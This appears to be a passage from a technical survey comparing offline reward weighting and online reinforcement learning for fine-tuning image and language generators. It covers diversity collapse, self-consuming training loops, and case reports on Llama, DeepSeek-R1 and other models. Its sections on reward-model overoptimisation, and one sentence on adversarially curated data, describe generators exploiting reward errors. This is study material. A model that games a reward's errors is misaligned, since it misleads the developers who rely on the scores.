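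Online mode-seeking training can be slower than offline weighting when the generator rarely samples a good answer. Suppose a generator with one logit per output gives a good answer once in 10,000 samples, and the answer has an advantage of 2. The expected policy-gradient push on this answer is about 0.0002. If the answer has 10% of the weight in an offline dataset, weighted training pushes it up with a strength of about 0.1, or 500 times as much. Offline weighting is therefore the better starting point when people or a stronger model have already written good answers that the generator rarely produces.

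Online training does not always win on benchmarks either, as the mixed results of GRPO against VAR show.

### When a fixed dataset is the better choice

The number of scores and how often training has to wait for them matter most when people give the scores. The table lists the number of images in several of the runs. The count for DiffusionNFT assumes 48 prompts per round and 24 images per prompt.

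| Run | Rounds of sampling | Images scored | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, offline weighting | 1 | 27,528 labelled, 16,000 more scored by model | People, then a reward model |
| Black and colleagues, DDPO | about 195 | 50,000 | Program or aesthetics model |
| Deng and colleagues, 45 prompts | 100 | 51,200 | Reward model |
| Deng and colleagues, over 100,000 prompts | 1,000 | 512,000 | Reward model |
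| Zheng and colleagues, GenEval | about 1,000 | about 1.15 million | Detector-based program |

At ten seconds per judgement, people would need about 76 hours for the labels in the first row and 3,200 hours for the images in the last. But the number of scores alone doesn't favour offline training. DDPO got more reward than RWR from the same number of scored images, and PRDP's online run needed only a tenth of the offline run's budget to match it. Waiting for human ratings is a bigger obstacle to online training. If each batch took a day, DDPO's 195 rounds would take more than six months, while an offline run would wait only once.

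This argument is weaker when a reward model supplies the training scores, because an online run can then score any number of new outputs without more human labels. But the generator may move to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model scores such outputs less reliably.

Offline training is also easier to control. Developers can inspect and clean the whole dataset before training, and they can repeat a failed run on the same data. Non-negative weights give the loss a minimum, and training for a single round avoids both the guidance problem in RWR and the feedback between bad samples and later training. These are good reasons to expect more stability, but none of the comparisons above includes a well-tuned offline run at the scale where DDPO failed.

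In robot control, new samples can be dangerous because each one is a physical action. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) note in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* that the ideal offline solution, which again has exponential weights, assumes access to each action's true future reward. In practice, a network has to estimate that reward. A method can also generate new actions and follow the estimated reward without trying them on the robot, as does FAV, which beat a weighted method on control tasks. However, the estimate is least reliable for actions unlike the recorded ones, and weighting is safer there because it stays close to the recorded actions.

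Online training has a clearer advantage when an automatic reward is accurate and takes little compute, the generator already succeeds occasionally, and a bad sample does no harm. Checking the objects in an image meets these conditions fairly well. If ratings are slow but affordable, two or three large rounds of weighting are a sensible compromise. They would keep some of the benefit Black and colleagues found from resampling, without having people score a new batch after every few updates.

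## Loss of diversity and exploitation of reward errors

Splitting a strong tilt into several gentler rounds makes each round easier to fit, but the tilts accumulate. If the rounds continue, the generator eventually produces nearly the same output every time. A single offline pass can also reduce variety, either because the target is narrower than the reference distribution or because the generator memorises the few examples with most of the weight. These problems need different remedies, even though they all lead to near-identical outputs for a prompt.

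### One exact pass

A single exact pass at a fixed $\beta$ does not cause collapse. It multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, which is never zero, so no output disappears.

The pass can even increase variety. One measure of variety is the effective number of outputs, $1/\sum_y p(y)^2$, which is 4 if four outputs are equally likely and 1 if the generator always produces the same one. In the four-output example, it is 2.7 for the reference model, which produces the worst output half the time. One pass at $\beta = 1$ raises it to 3.7.

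But a tilt can shift the balance between kinds of output that nobody wanted the reward to compare. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, give an example with two equally common clusters of points, both centred on a horizontal axis. One cluster is more spread out than the other. The reward is higher for points closer to the axis, so it expresses no preference between the clusters. Yet after an exact tilt, the ratio of the tight cluster's share to the wide one's is

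$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sigma_2^2/\beta}{1+\sigma_1^2/\beta}}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the tight and wide clusters. With $\sigma_1 = 1$, $\sigma_2 = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, the tight cluster grows from 50% to 69% of the outputs, simply because more of its points were already near the axis. The distance between the clusters makes no difference.

Their remedy penalises changes heavily in the early, noisy stages of generation, when the model determines coarse features such as the class of a digit, and lightly at the end, when it adds detail. In tests on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, it balanced the clusters better at a given level of reward. However, it needs the reward's gradient, and it is hard to reproduce with reward weighting because the weights act mostly on the early stages. A developer who can label the clusters could instead normalise the weights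 within each cluster, which would keep the clusters at 50% each, just as dividing by $Z(x)$ balances prompts.

### Memorising the heaviest examples

Overfitting can destroy variety even when the target is broad. Take the extreme case of a generator that memorises its dataset and reproduces each example in proportion to its weight. Two of its outputs for the same prompt come from the same training example with probability $1/N_{\text{eff}}$, where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size for that prompt. Let $H$ be the chance that two outputs of the previous generator differ. If the weights are unrelated to the content of the outputs, for example because the reward is pure noise, the new chance is on average

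$$H' = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}}\Big) H$$

One pass removes 17% of this variety when the effective sample size is 6, and half when it is 2. Ten passes at an effective sample size of 6 leave only 16% of the variety, even though the reward contains no information.

Real generators blend and generalise from their examples, so they lose much less than this. When Lee and colleagues trained on labelled images alone, image fidelity fell, which was probably damage of this kind. The remedies are to use more distinct outputs per prompt, make fewer passes over them, and flatten the weights.

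### Why repeated rounds converge to a point

Fan and colleagues prove what happens if a flow-matching generator repeatedly samples from itself, weights its samples with the same function $w$, and fits the result exactly. Let $q$ be the starting distribution and $q_n$ the distribution after $n$ rounds. Each round tilts the previous distribution:

$$q_n(y) = \frac{w(y)\, q_{n-1}(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{q_{n-1}}[w]}$$

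Substituting this formula into itself adds one factor of $w(y)$ per round, and the denominators multiply to a single constant. After $N$ rounds,

$$q_N(y) = \frac{w(y)^N\, q(y)}{Z_N}, \qquad Z_N = \mathbb{E}_q\big[w^N\big]$$

The constant cancels from the ratio of any two outputs:

$$\frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)} = \left(\frac{w(a)}{w(b)}\right)^{N} \frac{q(a)}{q(b)}$$

If $a$ has even a slightly larger weight than $b$, this ratio grows without limit. The generator's distribution therefore concentrates increasingly on one output if only that output has the largest weight. This happens quickly in the four-output example at $\beta = 1$.

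| | Reference | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best output | 5% | 29% | 65% | 86% |
| Worst output | 50% | 15% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Mean reward | 0.75 | 1.76 | 2.55 | 2.84 |
| Effective number of outputs | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The result requires a fixed reward and a perfect fit in every round, which implies unlimited samples. Convergence to a point also requires a single maximum among the outputs that the starting generator can produce. For continuous images, the proof by Fan and colleagues treats the density at the best image as if it were a probability. The conclusion still holds if the weight is continuous, the set of images is closed and bounded, and the starting generator assigns positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best image.

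Outputs with equal reward keep their relative frequencies, because $w(a)/w(b) = 1$. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version for a closely related process. If the starting generator has a positive probability of producing an output with the highest reward, repeated training converges to the starting distribution restricted to all outputs with that reward. One of the paper's experiments uses points from eight clusters, with a reward that is constant within a fixed distance of one cluster's centre. In theory, the generator should then still produce points from throughout that circle, not just a single point.

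A fixed pass-or-fail threshold is much safer than a graded weight because all passing outputs receive the same weight. If every weight is 0 or 1, then $w^N = w$, so the target never changes after the first exact round. A generator trained on its correct solutions to a mathematics problem would keep all of them in their original proportions. Keeping the best of $k$, or the top tenth of each batch, continues to change the target because some outputs always rank above others. Sampling errors still accumulate under a threshold, as in the memorising generator.

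### What Fan and colleagues measured

Their online method, ORW-CFM, uses weights of $\exp(\tau r)$, so $\tau = 1/\beta$. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a generator of handwritten digits to produce only even numbers. The reward was a classifier's probability that the digit was even minus its probability that it was odd. The reward came close to its maximum of 1. Larger values of $\tau$ led to less varied digits, though the paper shows this only in pictures.

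The theorem doesn't fully explain that loss of diversity. Every clear 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 should get a reward of almost exactly 1, and under the theorem, outputs with equal rewards keep their relative proportions. Either many rounds amplified tiny differences in the classifier's confidence, or the generator lost variety because it was fitted imperfectly to finite samples.

The second experiment used a generator of small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a compression reward. Fan and colleagues plot reward against an upper bound on the distance from the original generator and describe the result as a trade-off between reward and diversity. However, distance from the original does not measure diversity. A generator that made every image slightly darker would move away from the original, but its images would be as varied as before.

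Only the Stable Diffusion 3 experiments quantified diversity, using the average distance between CLIP feature vectors of 64 generated images. The reward was also a CLIP score. An ablation with the unusual prompt "a cat in the sky" compared ORW-CFM with online versions of RAFT and ReFT, two methods based on selecting or weighting high-reward samples. Each method ran with and without a penalty for diverging from the original generator.

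| Method | CLIP score | Diversity | CLIP score with penalty | Diversity with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 28.69 | 4.78 | – | – |
| ORW-CFM | 33.63 | 3.47 | 35.46 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 2.05 | 30.88 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 3.26 | 32.03 | 3.63 |

Overfitting and accumulated errors fit the results better than convergence to the best image does, although Fan and colleagues take the narrowing as confirmation of their theorem. RAFT lost 57% of its diversity while its CLIP score rose by only 0.6, whereas an exact tilt loses variety in exchange for reward. The penalty also raised the CLIP score of all three methods. With exact training a penalty can only lower the final reward, so the runs without one must have fallen well short of the optimum. The table is still good evidence that the penalty helps in practice, but the test was narrow because CLIP supplied the reward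 and both measures.

### The Wasserstein penalty

The penalty comes from the Wasserstein-2 distance, $W_2$. To compute it, pair up samples from two distributions so that the average squared distance within pairs is as small as possible, then take the square root of that average. Fan and colleagues chose this distance because the KL divergence between flow models is expensive to compute. They prove that the final image distributions $p^{\theta}$ and $p^{\text{ref}}$ of two flow models satisfy

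$$W_2^2\big(p^{\theta}, p^{\text{ref}}\big) \le e^{2L} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p^{\theta}_t}\Big[\big\|v_\theta(z,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(z,t)\big\|^2\Big]\,dt$$

Here $p^\theta_t$ is the distribution of the fine-tuned generator's partly formed images at time $t$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the reference velocity can change from one location to another.

The proof starts both generators from the same noise and tracks the distance between their images. This distance grows because the two networks predict different velocities at the same location, and because the reference network's velocities at the two images' locations differ by up to $L$ times the distance. Adding up this growth gives the right-hand side. $W_2$ uses the pairing of images that gives the smallest distance, so it can't exceed the bound obtained by pairing them by starting noise.

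The factor $e^{2L}$ is about 7 for $L = 1$ but about 22,000 for $L = 5$, so the bound can be far above the true distance. Training leaves the factor out and adds only the difference in velocities to the weighted loss:

$$w(y)\,\big\|v_\theta(y_t,t) - (y-\epsilon)\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|v_\theta(y_t,t) - v_{\text{ref}}(y_t,t)\big\|^2$$

The weighted runs in the DPOK study used the same kind of penalty. If $v_{\text{ref}}$ is accurate, the penalty is again equivalent to adding $\alpha$ to every weight for a single offline pass on the reference model's own images. If two equally common images have weights of 1 and 3, the better image has a probability of 75% without the penalty and 67% with $\alpha = 1$. A developer training offline can get the same target by adding $\alpha$ to the weights, without running the reference network during training.

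Fan and colleagues give a different formula, in which the penalty multiplies each image's probability by an exponential factor. Their derivation assumes that a trained generator assigns lower probability to examples with higher loss. This is false in general, because the exact solution of flow matching reproduces the training distribution regardless of the loss on each example. Their formula for many penalised rounds depends on the same assumption, so it is a heuristic rather than a proven limit.

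### Retraining on images that people picked

Ferbach and colleagues study a loop that can arise without anyone planning to align a model. Midjourney, an image-generation service, shows four images for a prompt, and users enlarge the one they like. The enlarged images enter public datasets such as JourneyDB, and developers may train later generators on these datasets.

In Ferbach and colleagues' model of this loop, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$. The next generator fits the picked outputs exactly, and its developer never sees the reward or the rejected outputs. As $K$ grows, each round approaches exponential weighting at $\beta = 1$. With finite $K$, the weighting is milder because an output can become at most $K$ times as likely in one round.

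One test of this used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image. In each of ten rounds, a flow-matching generator produced 50,000 images and then trained on 2,500 that had won the simulated choice. When the reward was a classifier's probability of "airplane", the generator converged on airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions still became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Counting classes does measure diversity, but it can't detect narrowing within a class.

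Mixing in unweighted reference data at every round limits the damage. Suppose the training set contains $\lambda$ picked outputs for every reference output:

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,(\text{distribution of picked outputs})$$

The first term alone guarantees that every output keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, no matter how many rounds follow. If a third of the data are picked outputs, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and each output keeps at least two thirds of its reference probability.

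Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, no output can end up more than $1/(1-\lambda(K-1))$ times as likely as in the reference data. The logarithm of this factor is an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(p_t\|p_{\text{ref}})$. The limit follows because picking makes an output at most $K$ times as likely. With four choices, the condition on $\lambda$ means that picked outputs must make up less than a quarter of the data.

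Their experiment with mixed data used $\lambda = 1/2$, which violates this condition for any $K \geq 3$. Even so, the class proportions stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The two-thirds guarantee does apply here, so no class could disappear.

Mixing in reference data preserves bad outputs as well as good ones. In the four-output example, suppose a third of each round's data comes from exponential weighting at $\beta = 1$ and the rest from the reference model. Training then converges to a model that produces the best output 28% of the time and the worst 35% of the time. Its mean reward is 1.35, lower than the 1.76 from a single ordinary pass. Mixing prevents collapse over many rounds, so a developer who plans only one pass needs it less.

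Reference data may also fail to protect against bad choices by users. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), attackers deliberately picked the wrong CIFAR-10 images, and a limited amount of real data did not stop them from misaligning the generator. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that people's preferences stay fixed. If preferences shift toward what the generator produces, the loop can change both the preferences and the generator. The paper proposes a way to steer the outcome by choosing which reference data to use and in what proportion.

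### Remedies from 2026

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee et al., 2026) points out that a velocity penalty acts on how the generator produces an image, not directly on the distribution of finished images. The paper's method, Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR), adds a bonus to each image's reward that depends on the other images the generator is producing. In one version, the bonus is the negative of the image's average similarity to the other images for the same prompt, measured by DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity. Another version rewards images for being close to samples from the original generator and far from the current generator's other images.

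With a bonus $b(y; p)$ of strength $\lambda$, the ideal distribution becomes

$$p^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y) + \lambda\, b(y; p^*)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a tilted distribution whose weights depend on the distribution itself, so an output loses part of its advantage as it becomes common. If the outputs in the four-output example are completely dissimilar, the bonus is $-p(y)$. At $\beta = 1/3$, adding this bonus with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the best output's probability from 86% to 65% and the mean reward from 2.84 to 2.58.

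Passaro and colleagues added DFR to an online form of RWR with signed advantages, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They report up to 29% more diversity than KL-regularised baselines at the same reward. On GenEval, one version scored 0.95 with 9% more diversity and 7% more training time than the baseline. On a text-rendering task, another version increased diversity by 17% with 1% more time. They tested DFR only online. An offline developer could estimate $p^*$ by repeatedly updating the weights on a fixed set of outputs until the weights stopped changing. That would reduce the influence of near-duplicates, but the weights wouldn't adjust if the generator's outputs became less diverse during training.

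Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, propose DRIFT, which also works online. They explain that a KL penalty can fail to restore lost variety in online training because it corrects the generator only on outputs the generator still produces. Once the generator stops producing some kind of image, the penalty no longer provides a signal to bring that kind back.

DRIFT generates twice as many images per prompt as it needs and trains on a cluster of similar ones, which removes outliers with extreme rewards. It also adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt and gives each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. Liu and colleagues report 4% to 81% more diversity than other methods at the same alignment with the task. The bonus changes which generator is optimal, although they claim it doesn't. By their own calculation, the total bonus over a whole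 generation depends on how unusual the finished image is. A bonus that left the optimal generator unchanged also could not prevent the collapse, which they attribute to the objective itself.

### Measuring diversity

Diversity is only comparable between generators with similar rewards, since an untrained generator is usually more varied than a well-aligned one.

For images, the usual measure is the average distance between the feature vectors of two images for the same prompt. If $f(y)$ is a feature vector of length 1, the average cosine distance between two independent outputs is

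$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[1 - f(y)\cdot f(y')\big] = 1 - \big\|\mathbb{E}_y[f(y)]\big\|^2$$

This average can hide a collapse. A generator that alternates between two images 0.8 apart has an average of 0.4, and so does one that produces a huge number of different images all 0.4 apart. The average also depends on what the features represent. CLIP vectors, for instance, move closer together when more images match the prompt, even if the images vary in style.

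Coverage measures sort the outputs into categories, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and compare each category's share with its share in the reference model's outputs. They detect the loss of a rare category even when the loss hardly affects the average distance, but only if that category was defined in advance.

For problems with checkable answers, pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose the reference model solves each of two problems half the time, while a fine-tuned model always solves one and never the other. Both have an accuracy of 50%. With eight attempts, the reference model solves 99.6% of problems and the fine-tuned model still 50%. With $n \ge k$ samples for a problem, of which $c$ are correct, an unbiased estimate is

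$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Pass@$k$ measures whether a generator can still find a solution, but it doesn't measure the diversity of those solutions, because a model that always wrote the same correct proof would get a perfect score.

### Why weighting favours overrated outputs

A generator can also converge on outputs that aren't good. A reward model's score is the output's true quality plus an error, and outputs with very high scores tend to have positive errors. Giving these outputs more weight therefore selects for overestimated scores as well as quality.

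If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with variances $s^2$ and $\sigma^2$, exponential weighting raises average quality by $s^2/\beta$ and average error by $\sigma^2/\beta$. When the variances are equal, half of the gain in measured reward comes from error at every $\beta$. True quality still rises as $\beta$ falls, so independent, moderate errors make the weighting less efficient but don't make the generator worse.

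Rare, large errors do make it worse. We add a fifth output to the four-output example, with a probability of one in 1,000 (taken from the worst output), a true reward of 0, and a reward model score of 6. The table shows the exact tilted distribution at three temperatures.

| | Reference | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of overrated output | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.5% | 84% |
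| Mean score from reward model | 0.76 | 1.28 | 2.21 | 5.45 |
| Mean true reward | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.58 | 0.41 |

When $\beta$ decreases from 1 to 0.5, the score more than doubles, but the true reward falls below that of the untrained generator. A developer who chose $\beta$ by the score alone would therefore pick the worst setting.

A small offline dataset partly protects against this. With 16 samples per prompt, the overrated output appears for only 1.6% of prompts. At $\beta = 0.5$ it gets nearly all the weight for those prompts, but its target probability averaged over datasets can't exceed 1.6%, compared with 84% under an exact tilt. The limit on how far weighting can raise the probability of a rare good answer also applies to a rare mistake. Online training removes this protection because each round can draw more copies of the mistake.

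The protection doesn't work against errors that affect many outputs a little. If a reward model slightly overrates saturated colours or long answers, the samples for every prompt will include some with that feature, and the generator learns to produce it. This may have happened with Lee and colleagues' oversaturated images.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller ones on its labels. They optimised language-model outputs against the smaller models, by online reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ samples. The smaller models' scores kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the gain in gold score followed $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model and $a$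 and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain therefore peaked at $d = a/(2b)$. The gold score fell less with larger reward models and more training labels.

Best of 16 has a KL divergence of at most about 1.8, while their experiments reached about 10, with tens of thousands of samples per prompt. Filtering a small offline dataset once is therefore mild optimisation by comparison.

Offline training can also have this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall for DPO and two related methods, sometimes before the end of the first pass over the data. These methods constrain only the difference between the two responses in a pair, so probability can move to responses outside the dataset. Positive reward weights always pull the generator toward responses in the dataset, which should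 make this failure less likely.

### What β, ensembles and pessimism can repair

Raising $\beta$ shrinks the effect of every score difference, whether it reflects real quality or reward error. This keeps one large error from dominating, but it can't make the remaining selection more accurate. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found in their online experiments that a KL penalty gave no better trade-off between gold score and distance from the reference model than stopping training earlier.

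With offline training, people can rate a sample of the dataset before training begins. The weighted average of their ratings, $\sum_i w_i g_i / \sum_i w_i$, estimates the true reward of the target for any $\beta$, so the developer can pick the $\beta$ at which this estimate peaks. A random sample will often miss rare errors, since 500 ratings have only a 39% chance of including the overrated output in the example. People should therefore also check the outputs with the largest weights, because errors in their rewards would do the most harm.

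An ensemble uses several reward models and averages their scores or takes the lowest. If two other models correctly score the overrated output at 0, its score falls from 6 to an average of 2, and its probability at $\beta = 0.5$ drops from 84% to about 0.2%. Taking the lowest score removes the error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that cautious combinations like this nearly eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-$n$. But an ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar training made similar mistakes, and that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors without ending it.

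Pessimism subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty, such as the disagreement among the ensemble's members, from each score. This helps when overrated outputs have high estimated uncertainty, but it doesn't correct errors where the estimated uncertainty is low. It also tends to reduce diversity, because reward models usually disagree most about unusual outputs. Suppose an unusual image scores 3 with a disagreement of 1, and a conventional one scores 2.5 with a disagreement of 0.2. Subtracting the disagreement leaves 2.0 and 2.3, so the conventional image gets more weight, even if people prefer the unusual one.

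## Reports from models in use

Developers of large language models who use reward weighting almost always choose its crudest form, filtered fine-tuning. They usually call it rejection sampling, and *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats RAFT as another name for the same procedure.

OpenAI used the method, which it called FeedME, for some of the first models it sold through its API. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's short description of it. Meta describes its own versions in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and the Chinese company DeepSeek does so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) reports a more recent case, a model that takes in images and text and acts in the physical world.

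| Model | Samples per prompt | Scored by | Kept | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeedME | Not stated | People, out of 7 | Samples rated 7 | None |
| *Llama 2* | K, value not stated | Reward model | Best sample | More rounds, later with PPO |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Usually 10 to 30 | Reward model | Best sample, subject to further filters | DPO |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Several | Rules, or a language model with the reference answer | Correct, readable answers | Reinforcement learning |
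| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | Several | Answer check and a language model | Correct answers with sound reasoning | Reinforcement learning |

None of these selection steps uses graded weights. This makes little difference when the reward is only right or wrong, but with a reward model they discard information about how much better the best sample was. Llama 3's final data mix comes closest to graded weighting. Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times and used only part of others, which is a kind of weighted sampling, but each weight applies to a whole source instead of a single output.

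### FeedME and a mistaken diagnosis

OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that raters had scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Many outside researchers thought OpenAI had used RLHF, because its paper on this family of models described PPO. A side note in an OpenAI blog post mentioned only a "similar but slightly different training method" for the versions on sale.

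The misunderstanding affected a debate about output diversity. A LessWrong post had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002 repeatedly giving nearly the same answer. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* retracts that explanation but not the observations.

A fixed threshold should not cause this collapse by itself, so the samples may have been narrow before anyone rated them. Jan Leike of OpenAI, replying to a question quoted in the discussion of the post, wrote that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. One commenter suggested that if RLHF models wrote the samples, fine-tuning might only have copied their collapse. Raters who consistently gave top marks to one style would have had a similar effect. Choosing between these explanations would require the training data or a controlled experiment, which the discussion did not include.

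OpenAI trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with PPO and a reward model. OpenAI describes each of the two models in one line and gives no reason for the change.

### Llama 2: repeated selection

After the initial supervised fine-tuning, Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat, using only rejection sampling until the fourth. For each prompt, the latest model generated K answers, the best reward model available at the time scored them, and the top-scoring answer became a training example. Later, Meta ran PPO on the model produced by rejection sampling before drawing new samples.

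By the third version, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is good evidence that filtered fine-tuning can be the main alignment step for a 70-billion-parameter model. But Meta's own reward models judged these comparisons, and *Llama 2* acknowledges that they may favour Llama 2-Chat. With GPT-4 as judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version still won over 60%. Each round also added new human comparisons, more prompts and a better reward model, so selection alone does not account for the improvement.

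Version 3 was also worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained it only on samples from version 2. A remark in *Llama 2* about sampling temperature suggests that each version started again from the base model. If so, version 3 could learn from earlier versions only through the selected samples, and its rhyming would have declined because those samples included too few good rhyming poems.

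From then on, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds to each new round's training data. This resembles mixing reference data into every round, except that the older samples had already passed a filter. Meta reports considerable improvement but gives no figures. It found the original problem by reading outputs, so other skills may have declined unnoticed.

Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples. The smaller models trained on its selected answers, so they learned from a stronger model's outputs as well as from the selection. Meta left the effect of this distillation for future work.

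*Llama 2* compares several answers to the same prompt, a diversity test missing from the four language-model studies that weight by an external reward. Meta generated 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5, and measured how much their wording overlapped. Over successive versions, answers to factual prompts became more alike, while answers to creative prompts stayed about as varied as before. Losing variety in answers to "What is the capital of…?" does no harm if the answer is right. However, the test used only twenty prompts and measured the combined effect of all the changes between versions.

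A narrower model also produces less varied answers to choose from in the next round. If all K answers are nearly the same, the best is hardly better than the median. Meta found that after RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3, and that developers need to readjust the temperature as training continues.

### Llama 3: what the filters removed

For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of supervised fine-tuning, each followed by DPO. It kept rejection sampling but dropped PPO because it found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

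If every fit were exact and the reward never changed, six rounds of best-of-10 sampling would have the same target as one round of best-of-a-million. The real selection was probably much milder, because Meta retrained the reward model as new comparisons came in and mixed the selected answers with a lot of other data. Meta also removed near-duplicates, which directly protects diversity.

Early rounds still produced data with too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Meta used hand-written rules to remove or rebalance these. Meta doesn't say where these patterns came from, but selection would not have removed them if the reward model did not penalize them.

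On code, the smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when they trained on data from a larger model, but training the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own data did not help and sometimes made it worse. The result for the largest model is what theory predicts when a model trains on its own samples with equal weights.

Meta's remedy was to check the code, which brought in outside information. Each solution went through a parser and a linter to find errors, and the model wrote and ran unit tests. When a solution failed, the model tried to fix it. Only dialogues that passed every check went into the training set, which held about a million. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't report scores with and without the checks, so it is unknown how much they helped.

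The second setback came from a filter that was too strict. Earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each response one point for correct code and one for good style, and Meta kept only responses with both points. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter favored easy prompts, as filtering usually does, and removed too many of the hard ones.

Meta restored the balance by revising the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed. Normalising the weights would not have brought back prompts with no passing response.

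Elsewhere, Meta used a loose filter that counted a sample as high quality if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or if Llama gave it the highest possible score. The two scores often disagreed, and accepting either one found the most good samples on an internal test. A cautious ensemble would require both scores to be high. Meta's rule misses fewer good samples, but it also lets in samples that either model wrongly scores highly.

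### DeepSeek-R1: selection between two stages of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning with GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

DeepSeek restored the supervised steps for DeepSeek-R1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand curated examples, ran a first stage of reinforcement learning, then sampled several answers per prompt and kept only the correct ones. Where rules couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other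 subjects. A second stage of reinforcement learning followed.

The table gives scores before and after training on these 800,000 examples, and for the final model. The Codeforces row is a rating and the others are percentages.

| Benchmark | After first RL stage | After selected data | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
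| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |

The first two columns describe different models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that DeepSeek went back to the pretrained base model for the filtered fine-tuning stage, rather than continuing from the model in the first column. So the second model had never been through reinforcement learning, but it learned from selected outputs of one that had. The difference between the columns therefore does not show the effect of filtered fine-tuning on the first model.

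On mathematics, the new model roughly matched the one that wrote its reasoning examples. This is a success for offline training, since it shows that a fixed dataset can pass on most of what a model learned in online training. It doesn't show how much the filter contributed. If the first model was right as often on the training problems as on MATH-500, removing its wrong answers would have discarded only about 4% of all its answers, and training on the unfiltered set might have worked nearly as well. On AIME-level problems, the share would have been about 26%. The biggest gain, on code editing, also has another explanation, since *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval to the additional non-reasoning and software-engineering data.

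*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* follows the same order: reinforcement learning, selection, retraining from the clean pretrained checkpoint, and more reinforcement learning. The paper explains that reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning but is an inefficient way to produce a lot of it. A language model also checks the reasoning for coherence, repetition and whether the steps fit the image. The developers favour questions on which the samples agree, because agreement suggests that a correct answer was not a lucky guess. But if they count agreement over all the samples, this rule also favours easy questions, which is the bias that hurt Llama 3.

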